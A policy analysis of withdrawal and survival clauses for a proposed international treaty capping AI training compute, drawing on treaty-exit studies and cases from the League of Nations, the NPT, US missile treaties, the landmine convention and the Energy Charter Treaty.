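The main evidence on notice periods comes from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), a study of 86 international agreements. *Exit, No Exit* finds that longer notice tends to accompany what it calls enforcement problems, where members gain by breaking their promises while others keep theirs. Limits on AI would create a severe enforcement problem, so following the usual practice would mean requiring long notice.

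Long notice periods may even attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines which environmental treaties states signed between 2004 and 2014, using data on 619 agreements. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, presumably because these partly protected them from a partner's sudden departure. This suggests that easier exit doesn't always bring in more members. But few of the treaties had long notice periods, and the result may not carry over to AI, since a state that quits a fisheries agreement can't overturn the balance of power within a year.

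Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred types of withdrawal clause they had often signed before. They suggest that government lawyers come to trust familiar wording and like to confirm their own earlier choices. States might therefore be more willing to sign an AI treaty if it kept the standard arms-control formula and changed only the details that AI requires.

Existing AI texts differ widely in their withdrawal terms. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence lets a party leave at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so if the Council's Secretary General received notice on 10 January, the state would cease to be bound on 1 May. This arrangement is common in the Council's treaties, and it suits a convention that sets legal standards and does not limit computing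 power.

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps training. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Members need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but the quickest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, and Finke chose the shorter time. He places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample, so most of those agreements require members to wait longer.

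The reasoning is sensible but leaves no margin. A member would have to detect the project on the day construction began and give notice immediately. If its intelligence services took two months to detect the project, the outsider could start training two months before the member was free to respond. But most data centres take longer to build than the fastest one, and Finke acknowledges that good monitoring of chips worldwide would weaken the case for such a short period.

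His figure also depends on the limit being high enough to require an enormous building. The limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, of the research organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), is 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

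An outsider could fit a thousand chips into a small existing data centre, so it might exceed that limit long before four months had passed. With a cap this low, no practical notice period would keep members ahead of an outsider that already had the chips, so members would have to stop outsiders from getting the chips in the first place.

The MIRI draft can set notice at 12 months partly because of its controls on chips. Members would track chips from the factory, restrict exports to countries outside the treaty and ban clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. A departing state might also have to surrender its chips. Few members would need to leave quickly if these controls worked, but if they failed, the long notice would be a serious problem for any member that obeyed it.

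The pace of AI shows how serious. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. METR has found that time horizons double every few months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, then over a notice period of n months they grow by a factor of:

2^(n ÷ 3.6)

The length of the tasks that the best models can handle would grow by a factor of about 2.2 over a four-month notice period and about 10 over a 12-month one. If they can handle 27-hour tasks on the day a member gives notice, at that pace they would reach about 58 hours after four months and 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, after a year.

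| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Growth in time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 3 to 4 months | About 2-fold |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Paris Agreement, after its three-year minimum | 12 months | 10-fold |
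| Washington Naval Treaty, after its minimum term | 24 months | 100-fold |

These figures describe AI development without a treaty. A cap on computation would slow the members, and an outsider short of chips probably couldn't sustain that pace either. A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a system ten times as dangerous. But the comparison shows why drafters shouldn't copy a period from an older treaty without thinking. The Paris Agreement's three-year minimum would cover ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth.

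A long notice period, such as a year, helps members when one of them wants to race, because it holds that member back while the others negotiate, strengthen their defences or prepare to resume development themselves. But it hurts a member that needs to respond to an outsider that is racing. Suppose the outsider is seven months behind, which is Finke's estimate of the gap between China and the United States. If the member's AI stood still during the notice period and the outsider kept its previous pace, the member would still be three months ahead after four months' notice, but five months behind after 12.

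A treaty could require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and shorten this to four months or less when the inspectorate confirmed that an outsider had crossed the limit. Requiring confirmation would stop a member from inventing an emergency to leave early, but a captured inspectorate could refuse to confirm a real one. The members could also respond to the outsider by raising their own limit together, so that nobody would have to leave.

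Whatever the length of the notice period, the treaty should specify what happens if a government gives notice and then changes its mind. Allowing it to revoke the notice makes reconciliation easier, but any new notice should start the full period again. Otherwise a state could revoke its notice with one day left and then leave at any time on one day's notice.

### Withdrawal during armed conflict

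A few treaties delay withdrawal in wartime. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, withdrawal normally takes effect a year after a state gives notice. If the state is at war when it gives notice, withdrawal doesn't take effect until peace has been concluded and the people the conventions protect have been released and sent home. This stops a government from abandoning its duties under the conventions once a war has begun.

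The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule. A member must give 12 months' notice, and if it is a party to an armed conflict when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The rule is attractive for AI because a government at war would be under great pressure to build military systems quickly and skip the safety tests. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept such a delay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the leading AI powers might refuse it too.

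The rule could also hold a country in the treaty for decades, because many states take part in long, low-level conflicts abroad. A country under attack from a non-member with advanced military AI might break the treaty. A narrower version could delay withdrawal only for a state that had started the war, but the members would then have to agree on who started it. The UN Security Council could decide, but the United States and China are among the five countries that can veto its decisions.

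## What happened when states withdrew

Researchers have counted several hundred departures from treaties and international organisations, but few involved security. The large studies therefore describe how governments usually behave, but the arms-control cases are a better guide to what might happen when a state leaves an agreement limiting AI development.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member in this way. Many of the exits were routine, such as leaving an obsolete labour convention or leaving an old treaty to join its replacement. Helfer excluded two-party treaties, threats to leave and withdrawal notices that were revoked before taking effect. The count therefore omits the American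 exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and every case in which a government gave notice, got what it wanted and stayed.

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. They searched news archives for departures from 534 organisations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year and have not become more common. By some calculations, governments carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. About half of the states that left later returned, although in 2024 the same researchers put the share at 40 per cent.

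An article for Good Authority, a political science website, interprets two thirds of withdrawals as a last attempt to negotiate change in an organisation. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if their power was declining. A declining state has a reason to act early, because its bargaining position will get worse. A government that expected to lose its lead in AI might threaten to leave for the same reason.

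The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring for an AI treaty than it sounds. Suppose governments carry out one threat in ten, and a treaty faces five unrelated threats during its life. The chance that at least one member leaves is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 per cent

The rate at which states returned is not very reassuring either, because a state that came back after five years would still have whatever it had built in the meantime.

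Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement powers. This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI inspectorate, but the evidence is mixed. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, while another team found no relationship between authority and withdrawal. In any case, hardly any existing organisation can order a great power to halt work in one of its most valuable industries.

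### What a departure does to the members that stay

The best evidence on whether withdrawals destroy organisations comes from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. Of these, 136 died, meaning that they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved their secretariat. The study estimated how the announcement of a withdrawal changed an organisation's risk of death in the following year, controlling for region, subject, size and the world wars.

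Withdrawals in general had no statistically significant effect on an organization's risk of dying, but when a founding member left, the estimated risk was about 5.3 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.4 to 20 times for founders and 0.4 to 6 times for withdrawals in general. The study therefore cannot rule out a large general effect. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that several departures together raised the risk, but the published version did not.

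Founding states may also leave because an institution is already in decline. Some left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War caused both their exits and its dissolution.

Organisations tended to survive longer after economically powerful states left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can prompt reform or unite the remaining members. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, likewise finds that institutional change after exits and threats of exit often strengthens them. But the statistical estimate linking powerful states' exits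 to longer survival is extreme, probably because no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. It doesn't show that losing a rich member is good for an organisation.

Commodity organisations may be a closer parallel for a treaty that limits AI by controlling chips, because the remaining members can't easily replace a departing state's share of the market, even if they can replace its money. Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and the association later collapsed.

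Withdrawal also harms the state that leaves. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt examined 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to quit a multilateral treaty while others stayed. He compared how many of the leaver's existing treaties its former partners ratified, before and after the exit, with how many similar countries outside the treaty ratified. Over the seven years after an exit, former partners ratified 7.9 per cent fewer of these treaties relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, which suggests that partners were reacting more to a broken relationship than to news that the leaver was unreliable.

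Exits from security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects, even for great powers. But a government that expected a decisive lead in AI would be unlikely to give it up to avoid losing 8 per cent of its partners' future ratifications. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the data exclude states that stopped complying without announcing their withdrawal.

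A larger limitation of all these studies is that none of the departures they cover could have caused a worldwide catastrophe within months, so averages across them are very weak evidence about a treaty for which one departure might. The studies also measure whether an organisation survives or whether states keep signing treaties. An AI inspectorate could pass both tests, with a full staff and an annual conference, even after the limit it was created to enforce no longer held.

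### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, had a withdrawal clause that looks strict even now. Article 1 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (UN Geneva) let a member leave after two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled all its international obligations by then.

Long notice sometimes gave a government time to change its mind. UN Geneva's *Chronology* (2022) records that Spain gave notice in September 1926, on the day Germany joined the League of Nations with the permanent Council seat that Spain had wanted. Eighteen months later, Spain announced that it would stay. Brazil, which had given notice in June 1926 over the same grievance, did leave.

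Japan's withdrawal from the League tested the condition that a departing member must have fulfilled its obligations. Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 and gave notice in March 1933, after the League condemned the occupation. When the two-year notice period ended, the League's Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, announced that Japan no longer had "any right or obligation as regards the League", according to a telegram from Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva. China's delegate, Victor Hoo, protested that on this view "any country could violate the Covenant and withdraw with impunity", as quoted in Time's *The League*. Hoo had the better reading of the text, but no League body ruled that Japan was still a member.

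Japan meanwhile claimed the right to stay on the League's main committees, and it cooperated with the technical bodies until November 1938. It kept the parts of the League it found useful after dropping the restraints. A state leaving an AI treaty might also hope to keep access to shared safety research.

Germany gave notice that it was leaving the League of Nations in October 1933. A document in the University of Virginia Law Library quotes its complaint that other powers would not grant it "real equality of rights". *When Germany Quit the League of Nations* (Literary Digest, 1935) recounts that Hitler introduced conscription in March 1935, seven months before the withdrawal took effect. The Treaty of Versailles forbade conscription, but Britain responded three months later with an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed. The notice period gave the other members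 two years to organise a response, and Britain used part of it to accommodate Germany.

Italy conquered Ethiopia while still a member of the League of Nations and gave notice in December 1937, after the League had recommended ending sanctions against it. Smaller states left for other reasons. Paraguay, at war with Bolivia, gave notice in 1935 over an embargo it considered discriminatory, according to a chronology on ibiblio. The League had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946.

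Before Japan and Italy left the League, both had shown that it could not stop a great power, so withdrawals did not cause its central failure. But they made a lasting impression on treaty drafters. Helfer notes that they partly explain why the UN Charter has no exit clause.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Its withdrawal clause follows the usual arms-control formula of "extraordinary events" and requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

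In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, citing this request and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. In May the UN Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

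North Korea's notice of withdrawal brought the United States into direct talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In 1994 the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, but the agency never got the inspections over which the dispute had begun.

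The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period it began in 1993.

Many governments and lawyers rejected North Korea's argument that it could leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 by resuming the withdrawal notice it had paused in 1993. The treaty does not provide for pausing a notice, and the events of 2003 differed from those of 1993. But the other parties never collectively decided whether North Korea had left, and the Security Council took no action in 2003. The Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty only after its first nuclear test, in October 2006.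 North Korea had tested six devices by 2017.

The NPT gave nobody the authority to decide whether a withdrawal was valid, and it set out no response to an invalid one. Governments still had 45 months to negotiate between North Korea's withdrawal announcement and its first nuclear test, because the country needed that long to extract the plutonium and build a device. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips and engineers in place could move much faster.

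### The two American exits from missile treaties

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. His government argued that terrorists and hostile states were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that the United States needed missile defences the treaty prohibited. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

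The notice period for the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went about as well as drafters could hope. In May 2002 the United States and Russia signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. On 15 June the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska.

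The longer-term effects are harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia might have developed some of them anyway. If the withdrawal was the cause, much of the damage came 16 years later, well outside the seven years that Schmidt studied.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It had the same withdrawal clause as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and both countries suspended their obligations.

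The limits in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty stopped operating in practice six months before the US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. The two sides did not reach a settlement in that period. Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles in regions where the United States had not, but said in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by that pledge.

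The American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty differed from its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. If Russia was cheating, as the United States and its NATO allies concluded, the withdrawal ended a treaty that restrained only the United States. Inspections had stopped in 2001, after both countries had destroyed their declared missiles, so no inspectors could settle the dispute. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted.

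### The landmine convention

Five European countries were the first to leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. They gave the required six months' notice. The five governments gave similar reasons, saying that the military threat from Russia had grown and that they needed every available means of defence.

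The departing states did not change their minds during the notice period. Other members and humanitarian organisations objected, but they could not offer these states the protection they wanted against a country outside the treaty. In December 2025, while its notice period was still running, Poland said it would resume producing anti-personnel mines.

Ukraine, being at war, could not leave the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines as its neighbours at peace could. Like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the convention does not let a state at war withdraw until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention's operation. The text contains no right to do this, and several members objected. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally in the convention but did not secure its compliance.

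The landmine treaty departures resemble the scenario that worries Finke, in which a rival outside an AI treaty gains on its members. They also show how several states with the same fear may leave together. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits don't set off others, but they make an exception for departures by powerful states. They also warn that states may leave around the same time because they share a grievance, not because one is following another. The landmine departures fit that explanation, since the five governments had coordinated their positions in advance.

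### The American departures of 2025 and 2026

The United States gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025 and left a year later. It had also given notice in 2020, but a new president revoked that notice before it took effect. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. It left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, and nobody enforced the condition, as with Japan and the League of Nations.

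The WHO began to shrink long before the year was up. The United States had been its largest donor, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also planned to cut more than 2,000 posts by mid-2026, nearly a quarter of its workforce. The American government recalled its officials working there, so the WHO lost expertise as well as money. Other donors were cutting aid at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the withdrawal caused.

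The remaining members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this might not have been possible with the United States taking part, but that is speculative. The negotiations had already run for about three years, and members had left one of the hardest questions, how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, to a later annex.

The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, on 31 December 2026. The country first gave notice in 1983 and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. UNESCO was better prepared this time because it had reduced the American share of its budget to about 8 per cent. An AI inspectorate could protect itself similarly by limiting the share of its budget that any one member pays.

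On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them connected to the UN. In Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only six formal intergovernmental organisations among the 66, including the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the others are forums, funds or programmes. A few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States can only stop funding them or taking part. Six departures would still be a sharp break, because the United States had never left more than two such organisations in a year.

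The announcement did not end every membership at once. Most formal organisations have a waiting period, and the UN's climate convention, also on the list, requires a year's notice. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that leaves the climate convention also leaves the agreement (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). The United States had already left the Paris Agreement separately in January 2026, so a future president who wanted to return might have to rejoin both. Drafters who build an AI regime from a framework treaty and later protocols should decide whether a single notice can withdraw a country from all of them.

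The United States did not announce plans to leave the UN itself, where it has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see this as part of an older pattern, in which the country stays in powerful organisations it can influence. An AI body might keep the United States as a member by giving it similar weight, but this would increase the risk of capture.

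### Leaving to bargain and leaving to do what the treaty forbids

Some governments give notice of withdrawal to get better terms. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. It negotiated lower costs for itself, particularly in relation to China, and rescinded the notice before it took effect. It had used the same tactic in the 1960s to raise the compensation that airlines owed to passengers. The tactic worked both times because the United States preferred a better treaty to none and the other members could grant what it wanted.

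A notice period can also give domestic opponents time to act. South Africa and the Gambia both gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, then revoked it in 2017. South Africa did so after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the Gambia did so after electing a new president. If the notice period had been only a few weeks, both countries would probably have left.

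A government that leaves in order to do what the treaty prohibits is much harder to win back, because the other members can satisfy it only by giving up the rule. Japan spent years trying to persuade the International Whaling Commission to lift its ban on commercial whaling, then left and resumed hunting in 2019. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and it later resumed commercial whaling as a member. Iceland still counts in the statistics as a state that came back. If an AI treaty let former members rejoin with reservations, a state could leave and rejoin to exempt itself from a training limit.

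In the security cases, notice seldom delayed the forbidden act for long:

| State and agreement | Forbidden act | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, League of Nations | Seizure of Manchuria | About 18 months before notice |
| Italy, League of Nations | Invasion of Ethiopia | More than two years before notice |
| Germany, League of Nations | Conscription, banned by the Treaty of Versailles | Seven months before exit took effect |
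| North Korea, NPT | First nuclear test | 45 months after the claimed exit |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Work on new interceptor silos | Two days after exit |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Test of a banned type of missile | 16 days after exit |

The two American cases show how much a state can prepare during its notice period. Both treaties allowed planning and design, so the United States could act almost as soon as its withdrawals took effect. Under an AI treaty that limited only training, a departing state could spend the notice period assembling chips, data and staff, then begin a training run the treaty had prohibited on the first day after it left. Twelve months' notice would warn the other states but would not slow the departing state much unless the treaty also restricted those preparations.

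The other members will often be unsure whether a state means to leave or only wants to bargain, and its government may not have decided. Offering concessions to a state that only wants to bargain may keep it in, but it also encourages others to threaten to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews at which all members can raise grievances, so that no state has to threaten to leave to be heard. They also point out that a painful exit can deter imitators. After Britain's difficult departure from the European Union, support for integration rose in other member states.

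How a departing state treats inspectors is one of the more useful signs of its intentions. A government that wants better terms loses little by letting inspections continue while it negotiates. By contrast, North Korea expelled inspectors before it announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. An AI treaty could require a departing state to give inspectors full access throughout the notice period, and let other members begin countermeasures as soon as it refused.

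## Duties that continue after a member leaves

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps the obligations it incurred as a member but takes on no new ones. It may also keep whatever it gained as a member. A country might join an AI treaty, buy advanced chips that only members can buy, learn how inspectors find hidden data centres, and then leave with both the chips and the knowledge. Drafters can write terms that prevent this, but the same terms will also bind a member that leaves because the treaty has gone wrong.

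### What a treaty can require of a former member

A survival clause is the most direct device, and a narrow one can work well. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court keeps former members answerable for crimes that took place while they belonged. The Philippines left in March 2019, and six years later its police arrested a former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant for alleged killings up to the day before the exit took effect. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let inspectors investigate training runs from a state's years of membership. But Duterte was arrested because a later Philippine government chose to cooperate, and a government that had just left an AI treaty might not.

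A treaty can also make a departing state return shared assets. When a country leaves the World Bank, the Bank buys back its shares, but the country stays liable for its part of loans the Bank made before the exit. An AI body could reclaim chips in much the same way. Knowledge is harder to reclaim, because engineers would remember the shared research and nobody could prove that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

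Inspections can continue after a state leaves if they are tied to equipment rather than to the state that holds it. If a country obtained a chip cluster while it was a member, inspectors would then keep visiting the cluster for as long as the chips worked.

Members can penalize a former member without its cooperation by cutting off trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, though its parties can exempt an outsider that obeys the limits. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project has a similar rule. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, but a non-member "in good standing" could buy access to some of the project's models and would receive a share of its profits. To qualify, it would have to avoid attacking members and verifiably refrain from training models above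 10²⁷ operations without permission. Non-members that didn't qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

A member could therefore leave that project without losing everything, provided it kept obeying the training limit. But it would depend on the goodwill of the countries it had left, since they would decide who is in good standing and the United States could block the decision. The penalty would also matter less to a country that made its own chips.

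The remaining members can respond together to a state's departure. They might release themselves from limits that made sense only while that state shared them, or impose sanctions. One draft AI treaty also allows them to use force.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, lets foreign investors in oil, gas and electricity bring claims against host governments before international arbitrators. Under Article 47(3), if a country leaves, the treaty's provisions "shall continue to apply" to existing investments for 20 years (reproduced in the Veblen Institute's *Neutralisation of the ECT Sunset Clause*, 2022). Investments made after the exit get no protection. Lawyers often call this survival clause a "sunset clause", although it prolongs the country's duties.

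The clause sensibly aims to stop a government from attracting investment, leaving the treaty and then changing the rules before investors recover their money. A power station, for example, may take decades to repay its cost.

Italy gave notice on 31 December 2014 and left the treaty on 1 January 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The decision accompanied a budget law meant to save Italy's €450,000 contribution to the treaty's secretariat, according to Wolters Kluwer's *What's New with the Energy Charter Treaty?*.

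In August 2014, four months before Italy gave notice, the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for the firms that held an exploration permit for Ombrina Mare, an oilfield off the coast of Abruzzo. The firms had been waiting since 2008 for permission to produce oil. Italy banned drilling within 12 miles of the coast in 2010, exempted pending applications in 2012, and removed the exemption in the last days of December 2015. On 29 January 2016, four weeks after Italy's exit took effect, a ministry rejected Rockhopper's application. The *Decision on Annulment* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, sets out this history.

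Because Rockhopper had invested before the exit, the survival clause protected it until 2036. In August 2022 the arbitrators ordered Italy to pay €190,675,391 plus interest. The award was about five times what Rockhopper had paid for the firms and more than 400 times the contribution Italy had wanted to save.

Italy had the award annulled in June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had not disclosed a past prosecution in Italy, a reason unrelated to the survival clause. Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment for €31 million, and it filed a new claim (IISD, *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment*, 2026). IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026) reports that a new tribunal was in place by April 2026, so Italy was still defending itself under the treaty more than ten years after leaving it.

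Other European countries left for a different reason. The European Commission considered the Energy Charter Treaty out of date because its members had not substantially updated it since the 1990s and it no longer fitted European climate policy. The Commission led an effort to modernise it, but the EU's member governments and the European Parliament did not approve the amendments. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023. The EU itself and the Netherlands left on 28 June 2025, and Spain, Portugal, Britain and several others left around the same time. Six more countries, including Sweden and Ireland, had left or begun to leave by May 2026, according to CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), a press release from a campaign group.

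The Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause leaves all the countries that have quit the treaty exposed to claims over old investments. In December 2025, six months after the Dutch exit, Shell brought a claim against the Netherlands for closing the Groningen gas field early. The government had closed it because earthquakes from gas extraction had damaged thousands of homes. IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure* (2026) attributes this claim and a parallel one by ExxonMobil to the survival clause. But only Shell needed the clause, because ExxonMobil began its case in 2024, while the Netherlands was still a member.

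### The attempt to switch the clause off

European governments could not delete the 20-year clause on their own because amending the treaty requires unanimity, as Kouroutakis (2022) explains in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament. He considered an "unconventional approach" in which EU countries would first change the clause among themselves and then leave the treaty.

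The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration article does not cover a claim by an investor from one EU country against another EU country. In February 2026, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement framed as an interpretation of the treaty. Its text, in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025), declares that the article never covered such claims, so the 20-year rule could not have prolonged them. The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2026, but by 9 September only Sweden, Germany, France and Bulgaria had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

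Arbitrators may ignore the EU's position that the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) does not allow arbitration between an EU investor and an EU member state. A briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026), reports that arbitrators had "overwhelmingly" rejected the same interpretation in earlier cases. *ECT Fallout* (D'Souza, 2026) describes one tribunal that called the EU Court of Justice's 2021 ruling on the issue "entirely irrelevant", but also two that accepted the EU's objection in October 2024.

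Even if every arbitrator accepted the agreement, it would not change the rights of investors from outside the EU. Japanese and Swiss companies could still bring claims, as could British ones such as Rockhopper. According to The Energy Industry Times, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to offer non-EU countries a second agreement that would reciprocally disable the clause.

Some countries that left may be worse off than those that stayed. In December 2024 the remaining members adopted amendments that cut the protection of existing fossil-fuel investments to 10 years for any party that ratifies them. D'Souza considers it unsettled whether the 10-year or 20-year period applies to the EU and Britain, which left before the amendments bound them.

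### How long duties should survive

The Energy Charter Treaty's long protection for investors made it very expensive for governments to correct an energy policy they had come to regard as a mistake. Kouroutakis concludes that a long survival clause burdens future lawmakers disproportionately, and that drafters should avoid very rigid arrangements unless they have a very good reason.

Long survival would do more damage in an AI treaty, because the technology changes faster than power stations do. Suppose that a compute threshold stayed binding on former members for 20 years, and that the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. The effective computation available under the threshold would grow by a factor of:

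3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

After 20 years, the number in the treaty would no longer relate to the danger that justified it. Over two years the factor would be nine, which is large, but the rule would still be recognisable. A duty to keep particular chips open to inspection works better over time because it ends when the chips wear out.

Drafters should also be careful about giving companies rights that continue after a government leaves. Forethought's proposed AGI project would sell equity to private firms, which might well ask for protections like those energy investors have. A government that left because the project had become dangerous could then face claims for lost profits.

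### Inspections after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exposed a gap in the inspection system. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as a state remains in the treaty. A state could build up a civilian nuclear industry as a member, leave on three months' notice, and use the same plants to make weapons with no inspectors present.

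Several governments proposed that states keep some duties after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France proposed that a departing state return, freeze or dismantle nuclear equipment it had obtained from abroad, under international verification. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the European Union argued that everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes as a member should stay under inspection after it left. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wanted the UN Security Council to adopt a binding rule in advance. Under this rule, if the agency found a state in breach and the state then withdrew, its nuclear material and equipment would automatically remain under inspection.

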